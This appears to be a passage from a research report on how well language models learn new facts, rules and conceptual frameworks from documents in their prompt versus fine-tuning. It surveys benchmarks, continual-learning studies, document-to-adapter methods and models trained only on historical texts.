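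The scoring is also imperfect. GPT-5.1 grades the answers, and Dou and colleagues found that people agreed with its judgements more than 90% of the time. If a grader wrongly rejected one correct item in a hundred, even a perfect model would score only about 85%. We also don't know how well people would do. Dou and colleagues didn't test any, partly because the experts who wrote the documents already knew the answers and other people might lack the background to follow the documents.

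### Local rules that models overlook

Zhong and colleagues think models fail mostly because they miss local rules about what a valid answer looks like. In their example, a model receives a manual for an event log and has to record anything unusual. It detects a missing event number but omits the warning label that the manual requires for this case. People could infer fewer than a quarter of such requirements from the question alone, though nearly all of them appear in the documents.

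Twelve existing methods for searching the documents or having the model check its own work made little difference. The best raised the score by less than one percentage point, and several lowered it. A search for passages related to the question can easily miss a general rule about warning labels, and the model already had the full text.

In the procedure that reached 28.1%, the model lists everything the documents require of an answer, drafts one, compares the draft with the list and repairs it. A list taken from a different task lowered the score to 19.8%, so the gain doesn't come just from having a list. In the test by Ying and colleagues, people had to write the lists of concepts that helped the models. Here the model wrote its own, and these lists at least partly covered 94% of the checks. Most of the checks it still failed were about requirements it had listed but didn't follow.

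This looks more like carelessness than a missing concept, but it doesn't explain all the failures. Zhong and colleagues describe most of them as near misses, and among the 281 tasks that GPT-5.1 failed by a single check, three quarters of the missed checks were about local rules. But GPT-5.1 failed about 1,470 tasks, missing an average of about five checks in each. It also did slightly worse on content than on local rules, passing 73.4% of the content checks and 76.7% of the local-rule checks.

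The tasks are also harder when the documents are long. Most models solved 25% to 35% of the tasks with documents shorter than 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of those with documents longer than 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest documents, solving 16.2% of the tasks. Length may not be the direct cause, since a longer manual probably also contains more rules that an answer has to follow.

### Rules to apply and laws to discover

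Scores also vary with what the model has to learn. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in the original test.

| What the documents contain | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, such as a fictional legal system | 18 | 25 |
| Rule systems, such as games and programming languages | 17 | 24 |
| Procedures, such as product manuals | 19 | 24 |
| Data and simulated environments | 12 | 18 |

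Dou and colleagues conclude that models are worse at inferring laws from data than at applying written laws. This would matter a great deal for research, but their more detailed results only weakly support it. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, well above its overall score. The low average comes from tasks with observational data and simulated environments, and some of these don't involve discovering anything. In one, the model receives Ontario's safety regulation for lifts and has to identify the corporation that appears repeatedly in the text.

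The differences within the other categories may be more informative. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required finding and applying explicit legal provisions. Models did much worse when they had to advise on a dispute by identifying the parties, weighing the evidence and reasoning from legal principles. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max, the gap was more than 25 percentage points. Finding the right provision is close to retrieval, but advising on a dispute requires working out answers that the text doesn't give, which is part of this report's definition of conceptual understanding. Invented mathematics was harder than most other rule systems, and most models solved less than 15% of those tasks.

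Documents with pictures are also difficult for language models. On *CLBench-V*, a 2026 test that includes figures, tables and maps, the best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1.

### Kalamang from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, is almost absent from the internet, so a model is unlikely to have learned it in training. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues built a test in which models translate between Kalamang and English using a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. Many models of the time couldn't process all of this at once. Hazy Research describes an extract of the book's most important chapters that is about 100,000 tokens long. Combined with the word list and sentences, even this extract was too long for Meta's Llama 3 models.

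*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) reports that when a model is given a grammar to translate from, most of the benefit comes from the example sentences and little from the grammatical explanations. Earlier results had suggested that a model could learn to translate by reading a grammar.

A model can use an example without understanding the grammar behind it. If it has a translation of "I see the dog" and the word list contains "bird", it can often produce "I see the bird" by swapping one word. To use an explanation such as "the object comes before the verb", it has to turn the explanation into a procedure and apply it to a new sentence.

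The book may partly explain the weak results, because its author wrote it to describe the language for linguists, not to teach it. Tanzer and colleagues thought this would limit models to a basic competence. The results are from 2023 and 2024, so they are mainly of historical interest. Researchers still use the test, but to compare putting the grammar in the context window with training a model on it, as in *SIEVE* (2026).

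Even a model that mastered Kalamang this way would have learned new facts (the words) and new rules (the grammar), but not a new framework. Linguists describe Kalamang with the same concepts they use for thousands of other languages, such as nouns, verbs and suffixes, and all of these concepts appear in a language model's training data.

### Randomly generated languages

Few people speak Kalamang, so translations into it are hard to check, and nobody can adjust how complicated it is. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues) avoids both problems by using grammars that a computer generates at random.

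Each grammar is a list of replacement rules. In a small example, S becomes A B, A becomes C D, and B becomes E F. C, D, E and F become the "words" t43, t51, t66 and t72. This grammar generates the string "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". The model receives a grammar and a string, and must classify whether the grammar generates the string. There are so many possible grammars that the training text almost certainly didn't contain the one in the question.

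Petty and colleagues tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3, in the spring of 2025. Most did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them did little better than guessing on the larger grammars, which had hundreds of rules. As the problems got harder, the models wrote less reasoning and switched from working through the rules to guessing, a pattern Petty and colleagues call "quiet quitting".

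These problems need a lot of work but no new ideas. Write G for the number of rules and ℓ for the length of the string. The standard methods for checking a string take a number of steps proportional to

G · ℓ³

With ten rules and five symbols, this is 1,250. With 500 rules and 50 symbols, it is 62.5 million, or 50,000 times as much. A model that wrote out every step would run out of room in its context window, although it could often take shortcuts. An ordinary computer program would finish quickly, so a model allowed to write and run one should do much better.

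A random grammar only partly resembles a textbook of interlocking definitions, because the same well-known method works for every grammar in the test, and descriptions of that method appear in the models' training data.

In RELIC the model receives the rules, whereas a scientist often has to find them. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, gave models only examples. Suppose the hidden rule is that a string is valid if it contains an even number of a's. The model sees a sequence such as

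a0 b0 c0 a1 b1 c1 a0 a1

in which each digit shows whether the string so far is valid (1) or not (0). It then has to predict the next digit when another letter arrives. The real rules come from a random sample of machines with three internal states, most of which have no such simple description.

Models up to GPT-5, from August 2025, did worse than a very crude program that looks for the last few symbols earlier in the sequence and predicts whatever followed them. Gupta and colleagues point out that a transformer can represent this method, so the models' design can't explain why they did worse. They also cite a study in which transformers trained on similar puzzles, involving machines with four to 12 states, learned new ones from examples better than such programs.

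The large models evidently hadn't learned to do this from ordinary text. Yang and colleagues similarly found that a small model learned to use definitions only after the right kind of practice. Developers might therefore remove some of these weaknesses by training models on such puzzles, although practice with small machines may not help much with a scientific theory.

### How close the tests come to a new framework

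Most CL-bench tasks seem to involve new facts and new rules. Tencent describes the test as built "from our own business scenarios", and companies seldom need software to learn a new science. Experts spent about 20 hours producing each set of documents, with its tasks and checks, which is enough time to invent a board game or write a drone company's manual, but not to invent a network of concepts as large as linear algebra. The documents average 10,400 tokens, while an 800-page textbook with 500 tokens per page would have 400,000. Dou and colleagues say that the knowledge in their test is new, but that the model already has the reasoning skills it needs from its training.

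The invented mathematics comes closest to a new conceptual framework, though a small one, because a short text can define several objects in terms of one another and ask for a proof about them. The low scores on these tasks are consistent with Byrnes's prediction that a model would fail with concepts missing from its weights. The scores could also be low because proofs are long and easy to get wrong even in familiar mathematics, and a single missed check fails the task. To separate these explanations, one could write a second version of each task with the same structure and checks but familiar mathematical objects. If the models did much better on the familiar version, the new concepts would be the likely cause of the low scores.

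Tasks that alter a scientific definition would also be worth examining this way. Like a physics student, the model would have to keep using the new definition instead of the old one, though it would have to replace only one concept.

Larger tests of this type will be hard to build, because someone would first have to invent a coherent science that nobody has written about. It may be easier to start with a real science and train a model on text that doesn't contain it.

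## The same knowledge in the prompt or in the weights

A model that does badly with an invented rulebook in its prompt might do just as badly after training on the same text, so the prompt may not be the cause. To test this, researchers have given one copy of a model new material in the prompt and taught another copy the same material through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's weights.

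### A metal that melts in the cold

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) invented facts and wrote them one at a time into small Qwen3 models with four or eight billion weights. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They tested each fact with five types of question.

| Type | Example | Answer |
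|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does temperature affect Zorvathine's state? | Below −10 °C it melts |
| Paraphrase | What does Zorvathine do below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How can someone turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid? | By cooling it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a Zorvathine vessel hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid? | No, the nitrogen would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How does its reaction to cold differ from an ordinary metal's? | It melts |

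They graded each answer twice. Strict grading requires an answer to the question, while lenient grading also accepts a correct statement of the fact. A model that answers the question about the vessel with "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" passes only the lenient grading. A large gap between the two scores means the model can recite the fact but not use it to answer the question.

When the training text repeated a fact in two fixed formats, the gap was 26 to 28 percentage points. It shrank to 3 or 4 points when the text consisted of 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The consequences might have given away some of the answers, so O'Neill and colleagues also trained models only on varied restatements and recall questions. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Variety helped more than repetition, since repeating the plain statement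 for eight times as long did not consistently improve results on the harder questions.

Putting facts in the prompt still worked better than writing them into the weights. With a new fact in its prompt, the original model got 83% of the application and composition questions right under strict grading. After O'Neill and colleagues wrote 20 facts into the weights using varied examples, the model got about 46% of such questions right for the first 19 facts. When they used repeated statements instead, accuracy on the earlier facts fell to 1%.

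An earlier version of the paper, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), tracked facts through 20 to 100 later writes. It concluded that when a model must combine facts or keep them through later updates, "the reliable channel is context rather than the weights". The revised paper omits this sentence, but its results support the same conclusion, at least for small models that answer without written reasoning. However, the fact about Zorvathine, like the melting point of K-17, is only a new fact stated in familiar terms.

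### Why new facts push out old ones

A network uses the same weights for many purposes, so training on new material can damage what it learned before. This is called catastrophic forgetting. To find out what makes a fact last, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on one fact and then on ten more. The model still answered about 46% of questions about the first fact correctly when they taught the later facts with varied examples, but only about 8% when they used repeated statements. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference.

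The models hadn't entirely lost the forgotten facts. In 54 cases a model failed every question about a fact, but its weights typically kept 69% of the increase in log-probability that training had given the original statement. More than two thirds of the wrong answers in these cases contained something from a fact written later. This resembles what Gick and Holyoak saw in people who remembered the fortress story but didn't think of it when they needed it. The evidence is indirect, though, because O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that the model could recover the facts from its weights.

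Average accuracy also fell on 100 items unrelated to the invented facts, mostly school mathematics and general knowledge. It dropped from 81% to 62% after 20 writes, even with varied examples. For a research assistant, this loss would probably outweigh the value of 20 new facts. O'Neill and colleagues tried to keep successive updates from overlapping in the weights, but this barely improved retention.

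*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in models that continued training on newer web text. Across several models, learning rates and update sizes, the versions that acquired more new knowledge also forgot more of the old. According to Dorovatas and colleagues, the most common remedy is to mix examples from earlier tasks into the new training. This requires keeping the old examples, and it takes more resources as the amount the model is supposed to remember grows.

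### Reversals, deductions and an imitation of calculus

A fact is more useful if a model can draw conclusions from it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of texts or put the texts in its prompt. One set described fictional celebrities, always with the name before the description. When given a description and asked for the name, the fine-tuned model was almost always wrong, while the model with the texts in its prompt was almost always right.

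Another set came closer to a small framework of linked concepts. Lampinen and colleagues took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. In the texts, "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded" might become "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony", and the model had to conclude that gruds are rony. The prompted model did better at such deductions and at reversals, but hardly any better on categories about which the texts gave only one fact.

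Fine-tuning worked much better when the researchers first had a model read the texts in its context window and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences. Training on this additional text often gave better results than putting the original texts in the prompt. The new sentences only spelled out what the original texts implied, but the model had not learned these implications from fine-tuning on the original texts alone. The better results from fine-tuning therefore depended on reasoning that a model had already done in context.

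In one control experiment, the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, and the prompted model's accuracy dropped considerably. They suspect that models use a long text less effectively when they have no prior associations with its words. A model reading about a new framework would have this problem with every important term. The prompt's advantage also depended on the size of the model. A smaller version of Gemini did worse with the prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning on some of the deductions.

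Lampinen and colleagues also invented a procedure that resembles differentiation. It turns *c*·*x*ᵉ into (*c* + *e*)·*x*ᵉ⁺², so 3*x*² becomes 5*x*⁴, and it has its own rules for sums and products. The models saw examples of some combinations of functions and had to apply the procedure to others. With few examples, the model that saw them in its prompt did better than the fine-tuned model. More examples hardly helped the prompted model, while the fine-tuned model kept improving. These experiments were preliminary, but they suggest that prompting may work better when there are few examples of a new rule, and fine-tuning when there are many.

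### Adapting to a changing world

A working system has to keep up with a series of new tasks and changed facts. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a test that uses news, software changes and users' personal histories. Its questions require a system to update outdated information, combine new facts with ones it already has, and recognize when it lacks information. Both retrieval and training failed in systematic ways.

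*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of adapting Qwen3-8B and finds that the best method depends on what has changed. On three unrelated tasks in a row, GEPA learned fastest. This prompt optimizer has a language model rewrite the instructions based on past mistakes. It improved the score by almost 40% during the finance stage but lost nearly all of that gain during the next stage, biology. A form of self-distillation, which trains each new version of the model to stay close to the previous one, was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

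Self-distillation did badly when facts in Wikipedia changed from month to month. Its score on facts that had *not* changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, though only 0.24, and lost some accuracy on unchanged ones. Among methods that altered the weights, reinforcement learning on the model's own answers improved the most on changed facts, and it did less damage to accuracy on unchanged ones. It did worse at predicting share prices from company reports, where a reward often reflects luck. Methods that compress documents into a compact internal form made little difference in any of these settings.

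These results are weaker evidence about documents than they might seem. GEPA kept a single set of instructions and overwrote it at each stage. An engineer could have saved the finance instructions and loaded them again for the next finance question. Also, none of the eight methods looked up the current Wikipedia article.

A laboratory can also adapt the prompt and the weights together. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen et al., 2026) alternated between improving the prompts with GEPA and training the weights with reinforcement learning, then tested the two parts separately. On a task that required checking claims against several documents, the trained weights alone scored 11.6%, the improved prompts alone 10.6%, and both together 21.2%. In mathematics, nearly all the gain came from the weights, which raised the score from 20.0% to 47.2%. But the mathematics model was unusually poor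 at following instructions, and one that followed them better might have gained more from the prompts.

With the prompts, the weights also changed less. At equal performance, the models trained both ways had moved up to 70% less from the original model's behaviour than models trained by reinforcement learning alone. This helped them learn later tasks. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, a model learned almost nothing from 400 steps of training on the document task, while a model trained both ways learned it about as well as a model that had not been trained on an earlier task.

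### Storing combinations or learning the rule

In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) offer a theoretical reason to prefer weights. They argue that a system that only stores notes can need far more examples than one that learns, because the number of combinations of concepts grows much faster than the number of concepts.

Suppose a field has *k* concepts and any two of them combine to give some result, as two drugs may interact. The number of pairs is

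N = k(k − 1)/2

A retrieval system has stored the results for *n* of these pairs and always gets those right. For any other pair, the model has to work out the answer from examples of different pairs. If its accuracy on these unseen pairs is at most *a*, its accuracy over all pairs is at most

n/N + (1 − n/N) · a

To reach a target accuracy *t*, the system therefore has to store at least

n = N · (t − a)/(1 − a)

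With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets 60% of unseen pairs right and the target is 90%, the system must store 0.3/0.4, or three quarters, of the pairs, which is 3,713. With 200 concepts it must store 14,925, about four times as many.

For the weights, Xu and colleagues use a standard result from learning theory. A suitable learner needs a number of examples on the order of

(d · log(1/δ) + log(1/β))/δ

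Here δ is the share of answers it may get wrong, β is the acceptable risk of exceeding that share, and *d* measures how complicated the possible rules are. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula. For example, suppose we number the concepts, and concepts *i* and *j* always combine to give the last two digits of *i* + *j* + *c*, where *c* is unknown. If concepts 3 and 4 give 12, then *c* is 5, so one example determines all 4,950 answers.

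But a prompted model can do the same subtraction. It then gets every unseen pair right from one stored example, and the theorem no longer implies that it must store thousands. The table shows how the number of stored examples required depends on *a*, for 100 concepts and a target of 90%.

| Accuracy on unseen pairs | Pairs the system must store |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3,713 |
| 80% | 2,475 |
| 89% | 450 |
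| 90% or more | 0 |

The theorem thus assumes the disputed point, that a model can't learn the rule well enough from its context. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't apply once the prompted model reaches the target. They expect the assumption to hold in specialized fields whose rules were rare or absent in training. This is plausible, but it has to be measured in each field.

The other half of the theorem is also optimistic, because it requires a learner that reliably finds a rule of the right type. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model may not do this. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a fine-tuned model couldn't reverse a sentence about a celebrity.

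Existing comparisons don't settle whether knowledge generalizes better in practice when it is in the weights or in the prompt. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Yao and colleagues in which agents did better with their reflections stored in the weights than in an external memory, especially on new types of question. They also cite Mosbach and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning and prompting with the same few examples generalized about equally well. Xu and colleagues propose giving an agent experience with separate concepts and then testing it on new combinations of them, with equal computing budgets for prompts and weights, but they haven't run this test on a leading model.

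### Turning a document into a weight update

Fine-tuning on every new document is slow, so some researchers train a second network to produce the weight changes directly. The changes are a LoRA adapter, a small addition to the model's weight matrices. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, one with eight columns and the other with eight rows. Together, the thin matrices contain 64,000 numbers, compared with 16 million in the full matrix.

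*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin et al., 2026) builds on context distillation, in which one copy of a model answers questions about a document in its prompt, and a second copy learns to give the same answers without the document. This normally takes a separate round of training for each document. *Doc-to-LoRA* instead trains a network on many documents and questions to read a new document and produce an adapter for it in less than a second. With the adapter in place, the model answers questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

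The main tests used Gemma 2, a Google model with about two billion weights. On short passages from a standard reading test, the model with an adapter achieved 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. On questions that combine several documents, it achieved about 86%. Context distillation with 25 practice questions achieved 75% and took almost eight minutes per document. The adapters could also store a number hidden in a text of 40,000 tokens, five times as long as the model's context window. This is an advantage for documents that don't fit in the prompt.

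*Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to a much larger model, the 284-billion-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash. With an adapter made from an unseen document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly given the correct preceding tokens, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. If the errors were independent, it would get ten tokens in a row right about a fifth of the time. The test measures how well the adapter stores the document's wording, and the developers have not yet tested the method on real tasks.

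Even where such methods seem to beat the prompt, the scoring may be responsible. In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) noticed that earlier studies had used a score that penalizes long answers, and models with adapters tend to answer briefly. When they checked only whether an answer contained the right information, adapters no longer consistently beat text in the prompt. Adapters alone were much worse at combining evidence from several passages. Using both gave the best results and also made models follow a document more faithfully when it contradicted their training. That could help a model whose old concept of an electron conflicts with the one in a new paper.

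Because adapters are separate from the main weights, they avoid much of the forgetting, and a developer can remove one completely. But a system with 10,000 adapters has to choose the right ones for each question, which again requires retrieval.

### What more training could add

On this evidence, fine-tuning on a few documents usually helps a model less than a good prompt does. Much of the best fine-tuning also relies on prompting. Context distillation trains a model to imitate, without the document, what it does with the document in its prompt. If the prompted model misunderstands a new framework, the fine-tuned model will learn the same misunderstanding. Writing out a document's consequences before training, as Lampinen and colleagues did, has a similar limit, because a model must infer them correctly.

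Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because the reward can come from a proof checker or an experiment instead of the model's own reading. The mathematics result from Tiwari and colleagues suggests that training the weights this way can give a model skills that an improved prompt doesn't. But the model learned those skills by practicing on many problems in a familiar subject.

Linear algebra is also one clear case of a whole framework carried in the weights. Current models can use it because their developers trained them on an enormous amount of text about it, with far more steps than the 24 or so that O'Neill and colleagues used for each fact. Byrnes's argument about the limited depth of a forward pass concerns training on that scale, so the failures of brief fine-tuning don't refute it. None of these studies tested a strong model on a large new framework both ways, once in the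 prompt with room for long written reasoning and once in the weights after training on thousands of varied exercises. Until someone does, a laboratory with unfamiliar papers has good reason to start by putting them in the prompt, and to try training on exercises with checkable answers if the model keeps misreading the papers.

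## Language models trained only on old texts

Building Byrnes's model would require filtering out every text that depends on linear algebra. When a framework has a known date, researchers can do most of the filtering by publication date. A book printed in 1910 can't contain quantum mechanics or anything people later derived from it, so a model trained only on books that old lacks those concepts. Researchers also know what physicists discovered next and can check the model's answers against it.

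In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed testing for general AI by training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. This account comes from *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on a feature in *Nature*.

In Hassabis's test, the model has to invent a framework. Byrnes's test is easier because the model gets the textbook and only has to use and extend it. The equivalent for a model with a 1911 cutoff would be to put Einstein's papers in its context window and ask for a consequence that isn't in them. Most experiments with historical models so far have been closer to Hassabis's test, but one gave a model worked examples of something new to it.

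### Python for a model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing, but on text from the web. Talkie came close to its twin in basic language understanding and work with numbers. It did worse on knowledge questions, though removing those that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

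Nobody had built a digital computer by 1930, so programming should be new to talkie. Levine and colleagues put a few example Python functions in the prompt, then asked for another function. They tested vintage and modern models of several sizes, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was right. This is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of passing (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The vintage models still did far worse than the modern ones, whose training text included code. The vintage models' scores rose slowly with size, and all their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to examples in the prompt.

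In one success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the encoder and changed the plus sign to a minus sign. The encoder numbers the letters from 0 to 25, adds 5 and takes the remainder after division by 26, so x (23) becomes 28 and then 2, which is c. The decoder subtracts 5 from 2 to get −3, and Python gives the remainder of −3 as 23, which is x again.

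Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The model did change the right character and leave the rest alone. But people have used ciphers like this since antiquity, and talkie's training text must have explained many times that subtraction undoes addition. Only the notation was new. A model that tends to copy an example with one random change might also find the answer within 100 attempts. A cipher that multiplies each letter's number by 5 would be a better test, because the decoder then has to multiply by 21, which no simple swap of signs would produce. (5 · 21 is 105, which leaves 1 after division by 26.)

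Larger models could show whether the slow improvement continues. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December.

### Light in separate pulses

张 reports that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Hla tried to get new physics from it by describing phenomena that physicists could already observe at the time. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) lists what is apparently the same model under the name GPT-1900, with 3.29 billion weights.

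One of the phenomena was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Faint violet light can do this to sodium, but bright red light can't. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light comes in packets, or quanta, whose energy is proportional to the light's frequency. An electron needs about 2.3 electronvolts to escape from sodium. A quantum of violet light carries about 3.1 electronvolts, and a quantum of red light carries about 1.8. Brighter red light contains more quanta, but each still has too little energy to free an electron.

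Machina Mirabilis once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's idea, but it lacks the connection between energy and frequency that explains why colour matters and makes the theory testable. The model didn't develop the idea further. Most of its attempts failed, and 张 describes it as mostly imitating the language of old texts without grasping how the phenomena were related.

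Hla also gave the model the thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity. In a closed lift accelerating upwards in empty space, people feel pressed to the floor as they would on Earth, and a beam of light crossing the lift seems to curve downwards. If gravity has the same effects as acceleration, it must also bend light. A model given this argument doesn't have to invent the central idea, so this part of Hla's experiment is closer to giving a model the textbook.

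### A computer with an enlarged lung

In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on texts from 1800 to 1875 and prompted it with words for later inventions. When prompted with "computer", it wrote that "the right lung is enlarged and hypertrophied infiltrated with pus". They attribute this output to a chain of associations in Victorian texts, from calculation to statistics, to the statistics of life and death, to diseased lungs.

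If they are right, the model interpreted a new word using old concepts, much as physics students take "inertia" to mean a force stored in a moving ball. But a model this small might write about lungs after almost any unfamiliar word, since 7% of its training documents were medical. Prompting it with made-up words would help distinguish the two explanations. The model also received no description of a computer, so the example doesn't show whether a document could have corrected the misreading.

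### Theories in disguise

Another way to test whether a model is reasoning or remembering is to give a modern model a disguised version of a known discovery. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, proposes removing a field's terminology from landmark discoveries and presenting them as puzzles. In October 2026, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reported a small test in which a model had to identify the "reinterpretation" in a pair of theories, meaning the one that keeps the predictions but needs less structure.

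The change from Lorentz's physics to Einstein's is an example. In 1887 Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that objects moving through it become shorter, which cancels the expected signal. At the Earth's orbital speed, the planet would be about six centimetres shorter in the direction of travel. Einstein kept Lorentz's formula for the shortening but dropped the ether. Measurements of this effect can't distinguish the two theories, so choosing between them requires noticing that Einstein's explains the same results with fewer assumptions.

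The model had 20 billion weights. Each condition presented three historical pairs and two invented ones 12 times each, for 60 trials. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%.

| Pair of theories | Named | Disguised, with data on how well each theory fits | Disguised, without those data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67 | 42 | 50 |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100 | 100 | 100 |
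| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100 | 50 | 42 |
| The two invented pairs | 83 | 25 | 38 |
| All trials | 87 | 48 | 53 |

The paper concludes that on these episodes the model behaved as if it were recalling rather than judging. The disguise failed for relativity because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) makes the theory recognizable whatever it is called. Puzzles like those of Mishra and colleagues could have the same problem.

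However, recall doesn't explain why the model did much better on the invented pairs when they had meaningful names, since it can't have read their history. The model may reason better with familiar words, as Gemini did when Lampinen and colleagues compared ordinary names with nonsense ones. But 60 trials with five problems are too few for a general conclusion, and the paper doesn't claim one.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

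A model can also make good predictions without having the concept that explains them. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) describes a study of this by Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan, who compare two ways of understanding the planets. Kepler's laws predict where a planet will be. Newton's law gives the force between any two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

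F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Under Newton's law of gravity, doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force between them to a quarter. This holds in every planetary system, and the same law applies to a cannonball. Kepler's laws and Newton's predict planetary positions about equally well, so testing a model on those predictions alone can't show whether it has Kepler's kind of knowledge or Newton's.

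The researchers gave a model many simulated planetary systems that followed Newton's law. It learned something about the orbits, but 张 reports that the laws of gravity it produced were all wrong and differed from system to system. Similarly, in the board game Othello, they found that models accurately predicted which moves were legal but did badly at reconstructing the positions of the pieces. The models did recover the underlying structure in very simple cases, such as when they inferred the length of a row of lily pads from a frog's jumps.

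The orbit model learned from planetary motion rather than from physics books, so its failure is weak evidence of what a language model could do with Newton's *Principia* in its context window. But the failure does mean that a test of a historical model should include problems of a different kind from those in the documents, since the model could otherwise pass by extending a pattern.

### The leap to new axioms

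In *LLMs can’t jump*, Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) uses the orbit study as part of a broader argument that language models can't invent theories like general relativity. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule in many cases, and abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising.

In Zahavy's view, induction couldn't have led to general relativity, because there was hardly any evidence against Newton when Einstein began in 1907. Experiments had shown that gravitational mass equals inertial mass to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which turned 43 arcseconds (about 0.012 degrees) per century too fast, and astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and it might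 also have assumed that Vulcan existed. Deduction couldn't have led to the theory either, because it has to start from axioms and can't produce new ones. Einstein arrived at new axioms by imagining physical situations, and Zahavy thinks AI would need a realistic simulation of the physical world to do the same.

Zahavy concedes that a language model might notice the conflict between the constant speed of light in Maxwell's theory and Newton's absolute time. He also concedes that, given Einstein's assumptions, it could plausibly derive general relativity and might avoid some of Einstein's mistakes. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them because of an error, which delayed Einstein by two years.

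The argument seems too strong as a claim about abduction in general. By Zahavy's definition, the astronomers who proposed Vulcan also used abduction, and a language model can easily suggest an unseen planet. The difficult cases are explanations that need new concepts. A lack of prediction errors limits what a model learns in training, but a model in use can pursue other goals, such as resolving a contradiction. It could propose many sets of axioms, derive their consequences and reject those that fail. Nobody knows how many sets it would have to try, and imagining a falling lift may have spared Einstein most of that search.

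Some new concepts in physics came from efforts to make theories consistent. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examines eight episodes from the development of the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, and finds that in four of them a theoretical argument came before any experiment. For instance, one known particle seemed to consist of three identical quarks in the same state, which quantum theory forbids. Physicists removed the contradiction by giving quarks a new property called colour. Language models that are good at proofs might take steps like this without a simulation of the physical world.

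The record so far is closer to Zahavy's view. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They list examples by AI for the first two but only a question mark for the third. They attribute this partly to human incentives, since many developers now build AI to predict rather than to find theories that people can understand. Mullainathan sees real conceptual progress in AI's refutation of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because the solution introduced small new abstractions, though it combined ideas from the existing literature.

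In a response to Zahavy's paper, the newsletter The Ruffian complains that AI's supporters can always answer "not yet", which no evidence could refute. Their answer would be easier to test if they said in advance what kind of model should succeed, and at what task.

### Weak models, bad scans and leaks

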